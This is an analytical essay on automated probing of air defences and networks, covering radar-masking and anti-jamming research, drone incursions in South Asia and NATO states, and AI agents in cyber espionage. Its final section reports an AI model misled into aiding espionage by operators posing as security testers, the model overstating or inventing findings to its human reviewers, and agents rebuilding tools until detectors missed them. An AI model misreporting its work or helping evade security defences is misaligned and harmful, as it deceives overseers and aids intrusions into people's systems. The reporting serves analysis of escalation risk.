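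How much a radar must change its behaviour to hide its goal depends on the goal. In simulations with 50 probes, Pattanayak and colleagues found that one goal needed changes about ten times smaller than another for the same degree of concealment. *Meta-Cognition* (2022) reports that a small loss in performance greatly disrupted the prober's inference. When the prober's measurements are noisy, *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022) suggests raising the chance that the prober wrongly concludes the radar has no consistent goal. A radar can also hide its resource limits. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry had a simulated radar slightly exceed its normal power budget, and the excess grew as the radar hid more.

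A radar following a single drone in peacetime can probably still do its job with some loss of performance, so hiding may do the least harm when probing is most common. But the masking papers do not settle what happens when the prober knows that the radar is hiding something.

### Learning by trial and error

Inverse reinforcement learning builds a model of the defender, but ordinary reinforcement learning can work without one. The software tries an action, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours actions that brought higher rewards. It also has to explore, because if it always repeats the best action it has found, it may never find a better one. A common rule is to choose at random with probability ε and otherwise take the best action found so far, with ε shrinking over time.

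*How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to a simulated contest between a radio transmitter and a jammer. The jammer attacked when it detected a signal above a threshold that the transmitter did not know. It raised the threshold after an attack, to save energy, and lowered it after a quiet period. The transmitter could choose from 101 power levels and trained for 20,000 episodes of 200 steps each. At first every choice was random. After about 4,600 episodes, ε reached its minimum of 1%, or about two random choices per episode.

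The transmitter learned to keep its signal just below the hidden threshold. Against a jammer that measured signals perfectly, it earned a total reward of about 36,600, compared with about 430 for a transmitter that always used full power. When the researchers changed how strongly the jammer received the signal, jamming rose sharply and then fell as the transmitter adapted.

The transmitter found the threshold by repeatedly crossing it, losing only part of its data rate each time. A drone that used the same method to learn when a missile battery fires would be shot at each time it crossed the threshold.

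Radar engineers have used similar methods to counter jamming. *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025) describes a radar that learns to choose its signal against a jammer that switches between three types of jamming in a set sequence. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) models a jammer that reacts to recent exchanges. The radar changes frequency several times within a pulse, because a modern jammer can identify a frequency within tens of nanoseconds. After each pulse, the radar directly observes only how well the frequencies it used performed.

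Liu and colleagues measure success by regret, which is how much worse the radar has done than the best fixed strategy in hindsight. For one of their algorithms, they prove that total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of pulses, so average regret per pulse roughly halves each time the number of pulses quadruples. A second algorithm models how the jammer reacts to recent history. In simulation, both learned faster than standard reinforcement learning.

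In these experiments, one side learns while the other follows rules the researchers wrote. If both sides kept learning, each would change the behaviour the other was trying to predict, and a prober might have to keep probing just to keep its predictions accurate.

### Why the most informative probe may draw fire

Software that chooses probes for the information they yield could tend to choose dangerous ones. This is an inference from information theory, and the radar and jamming researchers have not claimed or tested it.

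Suppose the prober wants to know when a defender will fire. Each flight gives a yes-or-no answer. If the chance of fire is p, the average information in the answer, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The expected information from seeing whether a flight draws fire is greatest, at 1 bit, when the probability p that it will is one half. At 10% it is 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08. The prober learns very little about what would draw fire from a flight that almost certainly won't. A system rewarded for learning what makes the defender fire will therefore favour provocations that it estimates have an even chance of doing so.

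Suppose a battery fires at any drone that comes within a fixed distance, and that distance is equally likely to lie in any of 64 one-kilometre bands. The fastest search sends the first drone to the middle of the range, the next to the middle of the remaining half, and so on. It finds the right band in six flights and draws fire three times on average. A cautious search starts at the outer edge and moves in one kilometre at a time. It needs about 32 flights on average but draws fire at most once. Rewarding the software for using fewer flights therefore encourages it to draw more fire.

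A poorly chosen reward could make this worse. If a nervous crew fires unpredictably, its responses will stay surprising however often the system tests it. A system rewarded for surprise, rather than for reducing its uncertainty about the defender's rules, could keep provoking that crew indefinitely.

The risk of drawing fire depends on what the software is meant to learn. If it only needs to locate search radars, its most informative flights are those with an even chance of detecting a radar signal, and these may carry little risk of fire. The simplest safeguard is therefore not to reward the software for learning the defender's rules for opening fire.

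Another option is to charge the system for the risk, by giving it the score H(p) − c × p, where c is the penalty for drawing fire. The best-scoring probe then has

p = 1/(1 + 2ᶜ).

A penalty of 1 bit lowers the preferred chance of fire from 50% to 33%, 5 bits lowers it to 3%, and 10 bits lowers it to 0.1%. No finite penalty lowers it to zero. The penalty also has to cover responses short of fire, such as putting missile crews on alert. Otherwise the system could learn to cause as much alarm as possible without being shot at.

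A stronger safeguard would be a fixed limit, such as forbidding any probe with more than a 0.1% chance of drawing fire, but enforcing it would require knowing that chance before each flight. About 3,000 similar flights without a shot would give 95% confidence that the chance was below 0.1%, provided the defender's behaviour had not changed. Limits that don't depend on the software's estimates are more reliable, such as a minimum distance from the border, a ban on imitating an attack and a cap on total flights. People could also approve each new type of probe and stop the programme when the defender's alert level rises. All of these measures would reduce the information the prober gains.

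### Does knowing more about a defence prevent war?

There is a reasonable argument that probing makes war less likely. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that because war is costly, there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may miss it is that each side has private information about its strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. Probing could make a settlement possible if it corrects a mistaken estimate of the other side's strength.

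Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The prober thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects 60 from war and will not settle for less. The defender puts the prober's chance at 40%, so it expects 50 from war and will concede at most 50. No settlement is acceptable to both. If probing shows the prober that its real chance is 45%, it will accept anything above 35, and the two can agree on a figure between 35 and 50.

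But by the same calculation, probing can create a disagreement where none existed, even if it makes the prober's estimate more accurate. Suppose both sides begin by putting the prober's chance of winning at 40%, so that both would accept any settlement between 30 and 50. Probing then reveals a gap in the radar cover, and the prober raises its estimate to 70%. It now demands at least 60, while the defender, which does not know about the gap, still offers no more than 50.

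If the defender also knew about the gap, it would concede up to 80, and the two sides could settle on terms that favour the prober. But the prober has good reason to keep the gap secret, because the defender would close it. The defender might also doubt a rival's claim to have found one. A prober whose advantage will soon disappear is also tempted to attack before it does. Fearon treats this as a separate cause of war, because a state whose position is about to improve cannot credibly promise not to exploit its new strength later.

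The optimistic argument works best when the prober discovers that a defence is stronger than expected, or when both governments learn the same thing. A secret search for weak points is unlikely to produce either result. Accurate knowledge of a defence can also make a strike easier, as it did in the Bekaa Valley.

The knowledge may also be wrong. Afriat's theorem can be used to predict a response only if the radar keeps the same goal and the prober still understands its constraints, and war can change both. A crew that tracked every drone in peacetime may care most about survival under missile attack and switch to signals it has never used. A radar that successfully hides its abilities adds to the error and, like older forms of deception, may make the defence look weak enough to tempt an attack.

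Searching many sites also creates a statistical bias. Suppose ten radar sites are equally good, and the software's estimate of each site's performance has a typical error (standard deviation) of 5 percentage points. The site that appears weakest will look about 8 points worse than it is, because the software has picked the most extreme of ten errors. With 100 sites, the exaggeration grows to about 13 points. Automation makes it easier to search 100 sites, so it could produce more convincing false weaknesses unless analysts correct for the selection. They can do so by probing the chosen site again and judging it only on the new results, though more peacetime flights cannot show how its crew would behave in a war.

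## Drones as probes: South Asia and NATO's eastern border

Two recent series of drone flights show how uncrewed probing works outside simulations. In May 2025 India and Pakistan sent drones at each other for three nights, and each accused the other of using them to find its air defences. Since September 2025 Russian and Ukrainian drones have repeatedly entered NATO airspace, and governments often struggle to tell whether a drone was sent to probe their defences or went off course. People piloted some of these drones remotely and programmed others before launch. There is no public evidence that any of them automatically used the results of one flight to plan the next.

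### India and Pakistan, May 2025

Gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, and on 7 May it struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups. Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft within hours, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction of the conflict. There is no evidence that either side flew a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace, so they fought across the border with drones, missiles and artillery.

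| Time | India's account | Pakistan's account | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 7–8 May | Pakistan attacked 15 places with drones and missiles | No attack took place | Indian guns and missiles fired at something |
| Morning of 8 May | India struck air-defence sites and disabled a radar in Lahore | India attacked without cause, injuring four soldiers and damaging equipment | Videos and debris confirm the Indian attack |
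| Night of 8–9 May | Pakistan sent 300–400 drones; India attacked four air-defence sites and destroyed a radar | No Pakistani attack took place; Pakistan shot down 48 Indian drones by midday | Indian defences fired again; the Indian strikes left less evidence |
| Night of 9–10 May | India beat off most of the drones and missiles | Pakistan attacked openly and destroyed a major Indian radar | Little visible damage in India |

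At a briefing on 9 May, Indian officers said that the 300 to 400 drones had tried to cross at 36 locations, from Leh in the Himalayas to Sir Creek on the Arabian Sea (The Wire, 2025). That averages about eight to eleven drones per location. The officers said the drones were possibly meant to test India's air defences and gather intelligence, but they also accused Pakistan of trying to hit military sites. The head of Indian air operations later described waves of drones meant to saturate the defences. One raid could serve all three purposes. A cheap drone that makes a battery fire uses up ammunition, reveals the battery's position and may help an armed drone behind it get through.

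The outside evidence supports part of India's account. Despite Pakistan's denials, videos, eyewitness accounts and debris show that Indian air defences fired on the first two nights. The number of drones is much less certain. The Stimson Center calls the scale of the attacks ambiguous and found no images of drone wreckage in India from the mornings of 8 or 9 May.

Pakistan accused India of the same tactic. In The News' *How Pakistan thwarted India’s attempt to destroy its air defences* (2025), an anonymous Pakistani defence source describes more than 200 Indian drones, including Israeli-made Harpys and Harops, arriving between 7 and 10 May. The source says they were sent to detect radars, attack them and report their positions for later strikes. Pakistan switched its radars off while the drones were overhead, jammed most of the drones and shot down others with anti-aircraft guns. Switching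 off the radars would have left it relying on short-range guns close to the sites it was protecting. The method did not always work, since on 8 May Pakistan's military acknowledged that soldiers had been injured and equipment damaged.

According to the same source, Pakistan then used drones in the same way. On the night of 9–10 May it flew YIHA-III drones into India, and when Indian batteries fired, the drones reported the batteries' positions. In this account, a Pakistani fighter then destroyed the main radar of an S-400, a Russian-made long-range air-defence system, at Adampur. The radar's destruction is doubtful, because the Stimson Center found virtually no observable damage to Indian military facilities after 7 May, although Indian officials acknowledged some damage at four installations. The drones may still have located the battery, even if the fighter's missiles missed it.

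The drones varied in how much human control they needed. India identified some of the debris as coming from the Songar, a Turkish armed drone that a pilot normally flies remotely. A Harop can home in on a radar, but it normally sends pictures to an operator who can choose the target or call off the attack. A Harpy needs no pilot and selects its own target. It circles an area until it detects a radar signal that matches its stored list, then dives at the source. Its rules are fixed, and it doesn't learn from the Harpys that flew before it. If either side changed its tactics from one night to the next, people probably made the changes.

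### How the drones moved the conflict forward

India presented its strikes on air-defence sites as a reply in the same domain and with the same intensity. But Pakistan denied sending any drones, so its public had no reason to see the strikes as a reply. Pakistan's chief military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Even Pakistanis who believed India's account may have thought that striking Karachi and Lahore, their two largest cities, was too strong a reply to drones over much smaller Indian towns. Some members of Pakistan's elite complained privately that their government should have hit back the night before.

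This is close to inadvertent escalation. India acted deliberately and believed it was matching Pakistan, but many Pakistanis saw its action as an escalation. A state that denies its own probes makes this kind of mistake more likely, because it can't publicly acknowledge that the other side is responding to them.

India's choice of targets also increased the incentives to strike first, because each radar it destroyed made a later, larger Indian air attack easier and left Pakistan with more to lose by waiting. On the night of 9–10 May, India carried out wider strikes, including one on Nur Khan air base, and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles. US Vice President J.D. Vance had already called India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation.

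Drones were only one cause of the escalation between India and Pakistan. Both armies were also shelling across the line that divides Kashmir, where more than 50 people died. If Pakistan's air defences had just shot down Indian aircraft, India had a separate reason to attack them. The drone exchanges came after the conflict had begun, so they are better evidence that probing can widen a conflict than that it can start one.

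### Poland, September 2025

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, at least 19 Russian drones entered Poland from Belarus. Most were apparently Gerberas, cheap drones that Russia often uses as decoys in attacks on Ukraine, and none turned out to be armed, according to *A Three-Body Problem* (Graef and Oliker, 2025). Polish and allied forces shot down up to four, the first time NATO forces had destroyed Russian drones over a member's territory. Others crashed after running out of fuel, according to *No Cause for Alarm* (War on the Rocks, 2025).

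Western leaders disagreed about whether the incursion into Poland was deliberate. *In Russia’s Long Drone Shadow* (Zvenyhorodskyi, 2026) reports that Poland and the European Union said it was, while NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, was more cautious. President Trump said it could have been a mistake, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s skies are Europe’s first line of defense against Russian drones*. Russia denied sending the drones into Poland. Days later, Russian diplomats reportedly told European counterparts that the autumn's incursions, which by then included three fighter jets over Estonia, were a response to Ukrainian drone attacks inside Russia.

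One innocent explanation, that each drone strayed into Poland because of its own fault, is unlikely. If Russia launched 400 drones that night and each had an independent 1% chance of straying into Poland, about four would do so on average, and the chance of 19 or more would be less than one in ten million.

Electronic interference could still have diverted the drones together. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals a drone navigates by, so the drone has to estimate its position and drifts. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones, and the drone turns onto the wrong course to correct an error that doesn't exist. One transmitter can do this to every drone that passes. A heading error of 10 degrees over 300 kilometres would put each drone about 50 kilometres off its route.

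Two popular arguments that the incursion was deliberate are weak. The first is that the drones carried no explosives, but decoys often don't. The second is that an accident was unlikely to coincide with the start of Zapad-2025, a large exercise in Belarus. PRIO's *Moscow downplays drone incursion on Poland* makes this argument, while conceding that nobody can disprove Russia's claim of an accident. But Russia was attacking Ukraine with drones almost every night, so the start of any exercise was likely to fall close to an attack.

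A better argument is that Ukraine also jammed Russian drones on most other nights, yet so many had never entered Poland at once. If the incursion was an accident, something unusual must have happened that night. However, Belarus warned Poland that the drones were coming, which fits an accident but also fits an attempt by a Russian ally to limit the consequences of a deliberate act. On balance, it is somewhat more likely than not that Russia sent at least some of the drones into Poland on purpose. The drones' programmed routes would be much stronger evidence, if investigators could recover them.

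Whatever Russia intended, it could learn from NATO's response. NATO sent fighters and fired expensive missiles at some of the cheapest drones in Russia's arsenal, and Poland investigated whether one of those missiles had hit a house. NATO also launched Eastern Sentry, an operation to patrol its eastern airspace that again relied mainly on fighters. Zvenyhorodskyi argues that the response exposed a shortage of affordable ways to shoot drones down.

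### The incursions of 2026

Many of the drones that entered NATO airspace in 2026 were Ukrainian. The Straits Times' *NATO fighter shoots down drone in Lithuania* (2026) reports that NATO jets shot down stray Ukrainian drones over Estonia in May and over Latvia in June and August. Ukraine had stepped up its attacks on Russia, including around the Baltic Sea, and blamed Russian electronic interference for sending its drones off course. Ukraine had little reason to probe its own supporters' defences, so straying is by far the best explanation.

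One night in Estonia shows how little time a defender may have to work out whether an incursion is deliberate. At about 2 a.m. on 1 September, during a large Ukrainian attack on western Russia, the Estonian air force detected around a dozen drones near the border. One flew towards the city of Narva, so Estonia activated ground-based air defences and Turkish fighters took off. That drone turned back before the border, but another crossed into south-eastern Estonia about half an hour later. The fighters did not fire, Myronyshena (2026) reports in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*. A deliberate probe could have looked much the same, with one drone prompting a visible defensive response before another crossed elsewhere.

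The most dangerous Russian case was in Lithuania. On 15 September, Italian jets based at Šiauliai shot down a drone near Kaunas, the country's second-largest city, and Rutte called the shootdown "collective defence in action" (NATO, *Secretary General and Lithuanian Prime Minister discuss eastern flank defence*, 2026). Lithuania reported finding explosives on the drone (Nerozzi, *Russian hybrid attacks ramp up across Europe*, 2026). President Gitanas Nausėda said it was most likely a Russian drone meant for Ukraine that Ukrainian electronic warfare had diverted (The Moscow Times, *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine*, 2026).

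The explosives support Nausėda's explanation that the drone strayed from an attack on Ukraine, because a probe wouldn't need a warhead. But the explanation is harder to accept given that Kaunas is about 300 kilometres north of Ukraine, so the lost drone would have had to cross most of western Belarus. Jačauskas reports in *Ar Rusija tyčia siuntė „Gerberos“ droną į Lietuvą?* that a former commander of Lithuania's air force did not rule out a Russian provocation. Straying is still the more likely explanation for a single armed drone, and Lithuania's president had no obvious reason to excuse Russia.

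A month later, another drone carrying explosives crashed in northern Lithuania. This one was probably Ukrainian. Ukraine had told Lithuania that it lost contact with a drone during an attack, according to Daily Baltic's *Sinkevičius says drone that crashed in Lithuania carried explosives* (2026). Lrytas' *Kaunas* (2026) reports that the defence minister linked the drone to an attack on St Petersburg and to Russian electronic warfare. Fighter jets had found it on radar, but bad weather kept the pilots from seeing it.

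| Incident | Drones | Most likely explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, September 2025 | At least 19 Russian, unarmed | Russia routed some of them deliberately | Low |
| Estonia and Latvia, May to August 2026 | Ukrainian | Stray | High |
| Estonia, 1 September 2026 | Probably Ukrainian | Stray | Moderate |
| Lithuania, 15 September 2026 | One Russian, carrying explosives | Stray | Moderate |
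| Lithuania, 18 October 2026 | One probably Ukrainian, carrying explosives | Stray | High |

NATO's public statements do not establish whether the violations of Polish and Romanian airspace were deliberate. NATO's members met on 12 August to discuss them (NATO, 2026), and *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports that the members declared Russia fully responsible. But a government can hold Russia responsible for a stray drone on the grounds that Russia started the war.

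Gerberas and similar long-range drones usually follow a route programmed before launch, though some versions can also carry a radio link. The Lithuanian prime minister described the October drone as an FPV (first-person view) drone, which a pilot normally steers through its camera. A drone that has lost its satellite signal or its pilot may seem to be making choices when it is only following damaged instructions.

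### Drones over Western Europe

Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn (2026), in *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe*, examine reported drone flights farther west, over a dozen NATO states and Ireland, between August 2024 and February 2026. Many took place at night near airports, naval bases or air bases, too far from Ukraine to be plausibly explained as strays. Edwards and colleagues judge it highly likely that Russia ran a drone campaign, partly to test how quickly air defences responded and what would make officials act. They think it likely that ships linked to Russia launched some of the drones.

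The main difficulty is knowing whether the drones existed. Journalists at the Dutch outlets Trouw and Dronewatch examined 61 reported sightings from the autumn of 2025 and found no confirmation of a hostile or illegal drone in 55 of them. Edwards and colleagues reply that European sensors were too poor to confirm many real flights. That is reasonable, but it makes an unconfirmed sighting weak evidence for either side. They also suggest that Russia may have wanted to create this confusion, which makes their theory harder to disprove.

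The evidence of Russian involvement is stronger in some cases. In February 2026 the Swedish military assessed that a drone jammed near the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle was Russian and had come from a Russian spy ship. Graef and Oliker cite a separate investigation that found apparent links between drones over military airfields and freighters with Russian crews. Edwards and colleagues concede, however, that no European government had publicly blamed Russia for a particular sighting over Western or Northern Europe.

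If these drones were probes, people were probably flying them, because Edwards and colleagues say that most of the likely models need a pilot and a second operator. The technology mainly let people probe from a ship outside territorial waters, with an aircraft that many radars would miss and that its owner could disown.

### NATO changes its rules

The incursions pushed NATO to make it easier to shoot drones down. In June 2026, ahead of a summit in Ankara the next month, member states wanted to give the alliance's top military commander more freedom to do so (European Pravda, *ЗМІ*, 2026). By September the most senior US Air Force officer in Europe was implementing a new NATO air-defence plan (Altman, *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense*, 2026). NATO expects its Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative to have a first counter-drone capability in 2027 (Adamowski,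 *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*, 2026).

Two episodes in November 2026 show what the responses can reveal. NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed, on a night when four drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons were moving from Belarus towards the border (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026). The failures showed a limit of the fighters. Later that month, Poland authorised its forces to shoot down a Russian drone but held fire when it turned east (Vivdych, *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones*, 2026). This suggested that a drone may avoid being shot down by turning back.

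Drones let a rival learn a defender's rules for opening fire without risking an aircrew. Giving commanders more freedom to fire may discourage such flights, but it also makes each flight more likely to end in shooting and gives governments less time to establish whose drone it was.

### Why volume matters

If each probe independently has a chance p of causing a serious incident, the chance of at least one such incident in n probes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, that chance is 9.5% for 100 probes, just over 50% for 693 and 95% for 3,000.

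If automation increased the number of probes from 100 to 3,000, a state would have to cut the risk of each probe from one in 1,000 to about one in 30,000 to keep the total risk at 9.5%.

The assumption of independence fails when drones arrive together. India's defenders faced 300 to 400 drones on the night of 8–9 May, but they did not make a separate political decision about each one. If a state sends 3,000 drones in ten waves of 300, and each wave has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident, the total chance is about 9.6%, far below 95%. But a wave may be much more dangerous than the same drones sent separately. A government can ignore one small drone on its border, but several hundred in a night may look like an attack it must answer. In that case, p rises with the number of drones.

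### Does losing a drone provoke less than losing a crew?

In *Wargame of Drones* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had groups of national security professionals play through similar crises that differed mainly in whether the aircraft involved was a drone or had a crew. Groups that lost a drone responded with more restraint than groups that lost a crewed aircraft, and a survey experiment supported the result. Lin-Greenberg calls this remote-controlled restraint. When nobody has been killed or captured, leaders feel less anger, face less pressure to retaliate and have no crew to rescue.

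Comparing matched games is a better test than comparing historical incidents, because the players face the same rival and dispute. But the games are less realistic, since players know nobody will die and don't have to face voters. The games also tested the loss of individual aircraft, which is much closer to Cold War reconnaissance than to sending hundreds of drones in one night.

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large remotely operated surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone was in international airspace, while Iran said it was in Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then cancelled them. He said they might have killed 150 people, which would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed drone. An Iranian commander said Iran could also have shot down a crewed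 American patrol aircraft nearby but had chosen not to. The absence of a crew may therefore have made Iran more willing to fire and the United States less willing to retaliate. Even so, the United States came within hours of launching air strikes over the loss of a drone.

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9, a remotely piloted drone, over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it and one hit its propeller, so the operators brought it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. The United States released a video, senior defence officials from both countries spoke by telephone, and American surveillance flights continued.

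It is hard to know how much of that restraint came from the absence of a crew. In September 2022, also over the Black Sea, a Russian fighter had released a missile near a British surveillance aircraft carrying up to 30 people. Britain publicly accepted Russia's explanation of a technical malfunction. The two cases are not equivalent, because nobody was hurt, but Western governments were clearly trying to avoid a war with Russia whether or not their aircraft had crews.

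A closer comparison comes from Türkiye, which in October 2015 shot down a drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. American officials believed the drone was Russian, but Russia denied owning it, and the matter went no further. Less than six weeks later Türkiye shot down a Russian Su-24 near the same border, and one of the two crew members died. Russia imposed sanctions, relations deteriorated sharply, and Türkiye eventually backed down, as Graef and Oliker describe. Russia could deny that the drone was its own, which it could not do with a dead pilot. Deniability and the absence of a crew both reduced the pressure on Russia to respond, but we can't tell from these two cases how much each contributed.

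### Do lower stakes outweigh more incidents?

The expected number of crises is the number of flights multiplied by the chance that a flight ends in a loss and by the chance that a loss leads to a serious crisis. The figures in this table are invented to show how the balance can change.

| Type of probing | Flights | Chance of a loss per flight | Chance of a crisis per loss | Expected crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
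| Crewed aircraft | 100 | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02 |
| Drones, with the same loss rate | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.015 |
| Drones, with defenders more willing to fire | 3,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.15 |

In the second row, a drone loss is 40 times less likely to cause a crisis than the loss of a crew, which is just enough to offset 30 times as many flights. In the third row, defenders also fire ten times as often, and the drones become more dangerous overall. Iran's decision to shoot at the Global Hawk and spare the patrol aircraft suggests that the loss rate can rise, though one case is not enough to estimate by how much. Loss rates from Cold War reconnaissance flights are a poor guide because most of those aircraft had crews.

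Lin-Greenberg argues in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that drones make military operations more frequent but less likely to grow into wider conflicts. The evidence supports this reasonably well for isolated peacetime flights. None of the incursions into NATO states led to fighting between NATO and Russia, even after allied forces shot down Russian drones.

Having no pilot aboard is less of an advantage when a drone incident can kill other people. Both drones that came down in Lithuania in September and October 2026 carried explosives. During the exchanges of May 2025, India accused Pakistan of keeping its airspace open and using airliners as a shield while Indian defences were firing at drones. If a defender hits an airliner, or a stray warhead lands on a block of flats, the lack of a pilot will do little to ease tensions.

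Most of the evidence for restraint also concerns the state that loses the drone, but in May 2025 the state that shot the drones down escalated. By its own account, India stopped the Pakistani drones with little damage, and it still attacked Pakistan's air-defence radars in reply. Pakistan had less to avenge because the drones had no crew, but India had no more reason to tolerate the intrusion.

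## AI agents that probe computer networks

Software that chooses its own next probe is already used on computer networks, though its use in drone flights is still undocumented. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can run commands on a computer, read the results and choose its next step. It is a learning system in the limited sense that each result changes what it tries next, even if the underlying model stays the same.

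### How a network probe differs from a flight

A network probe also works by provoking a response. Software sends messages to a rival's computers, and the replies show which programs the computers run and where an intruder might get in. But the computers reply automatically, as they do to millions of ordinary messages, so the defenders may not notice for months. In 2020 Russian intelligence entered the networks of several US government departments through a tampered update to software from the American company SolarWinds. A security firm uncovered the operation in December, months after it began.

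An intruder keeps its access to a network until somebody finds it and shuts it out, whereas a probing flight ends when the aircraft returns home. An account that lets an intruder read a power company's control settings may also let the intruder change them, while recording a radar's signal does not disable the radar. Espionage and preparation for an attack on a network can therefore look the same until the attack starts.

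In February 2026 the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks, according to OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Department of Defense Begins Developing AI Weapons to Penetrate Chinese Networks*, which credits the story to the Financial Times, adds that the findings would go into American war plans. China expressed strong concern and promised protective measures, according to the OECD's *China Raises Concerns Over US Plans for AI-Powered Cyber Operations* (2026). The reports describe talks about building tools, so they are not evidence that the United States has used AI in this way. But if China later finds an AI agent in its power grid, it will have good reason to suspect that the probing is part of war planning.

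### The cybersecurity dilemma

The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this problem the cybersecurity dilemma. Suppose one state breaks into a rival's networks to learn what the rival's hackers are planning and protect itself. The rival finds the intrusion, cannot tell that the motive was defensive, and breaks into the first state's networks in return. Although both acted to protect themselves, each now has an intruder in its networks that could do harm.

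Hoffman (2021) argues in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* that defences based on machine learning could make the dilemma worse. Such a defence learns from examples to recognise malicious software or abnormal activity. An attacker who knows how it does this can look for cases it gets wrong. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber did this with a commercial antivirus product and got it to accept 84% of a sample of 384 malicious files as harmless. The manufacturer disputed that the flaw was universal and said it had fixed it.

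That product was on sale, so anyone could study it. But a rival state's most sensitive networks may use defences that outsiders never see, so an attacker may need to break in and copy or sabotage those defences while the rival is still developing them.

The attacker could instead test the finished defence repeatedly. If a detector catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that it catches all 500 of 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Hoffman takes this example from a scientist at the security company CrowdStrike. The example assumes that the defender ignores the first few hundred alarms, but a competent defender would react to them. An attacker with a copy of the defence could test it in private without alerting the defender, which is why stealing a copy early is so valuable.

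Defenders have a similar reason to intrude. Retraining a machine-learning system to resist one kind of deception can leave it open to another, and one group of researchers defeated 13 published defences. A defender that cannot prepare for every attack would want to know which one its rival has chosen, and the surest way to find out is to look inside the rival's networks.

An intrusion also becomes more alarming for the state that discovers it. The state may have no quick way to check whether the intruder found a fatal flaw in its defensive system, whereas the loss from a stolen file is known. In terms of Ellsberg's critical risk, the state now expects to lose more if its rival strikes first. The intruder may also prefer to act early in a crisis, because a method tailored to one version of a defence may stop working when the defence changes.

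Hoffman calls this a possible worst case and assumes, without arguing the point, that machine-learning defences will become good enough to force attackers to break in early. If these defences stay easy to fool, attackers will have no more need to break in early than they do now. The argument about misreading is stronger because it requires only that spying and preparing an attack look alike, and they already do.

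### Old intrusions found in a new crisis

Hoffman also warns that a state could find a months-old intrusion during a crisis and mistake it for an imminent attack. Simple arithmetic suggests this could happen often. Suppose a rival has 40 hidden points of access in a state's networks, and defenders normally have a 2% chance of finding each one in a given month, so they find about one a month. If they search much harder when a crisis begins and the chance rises to 20%, they find about eight a month, even though the rival has made no new intrusions.

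These figures are invented, but the effect requires only that intrusions are hidden and that defenders search more thoroughly. Automation could make it practical to maintain 400 points of access, of which the defenders would find 80. Investigators can often work out when an intruder first got in, and a date from the previous year would be reassuring. But this may take days, and ministers will hear the number of intrusions first.

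### Campaigns that software mostly ran

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, detected a spying campaign that used Claude and that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as security firms testing their clients' defences.

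People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. The software chose its own steps between those decisions. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

The reviewer had ten minutes to check four hours of work, so depended heavily on Claude's own account of it. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. Such errors are a nuisance for a spy, but they would be more serious if a military planner believed a false report that a rival's air-defence network was open to attack, because the planner would underestimate the risks of striking first.

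Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One group, whose methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian government bodies or drone manufacturers. Its agents checked whether security products had detected its tools and, if so, rebuilt the tools until they went undetected. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

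This case involved learning by trial and error against a live defence, which the radar and jamming researchers had reported only in simulation. Of the publicly documented cases, it comes closest to a learning system running its own probing campaign against a state. People still set the objectives, and the targets were mostly email accounts and office networks.

The spread of these tools also makes it harder to tell who is behind an intrusion. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat an operation's sophistication as a reliable sign of who ran it, since individuals and criminal gangs now run campaigns that recently needed a team of specialists. During a crisis, a government could blame a criminal's skilful intrusion on a rival it already fears.

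### The test on a simulated company network

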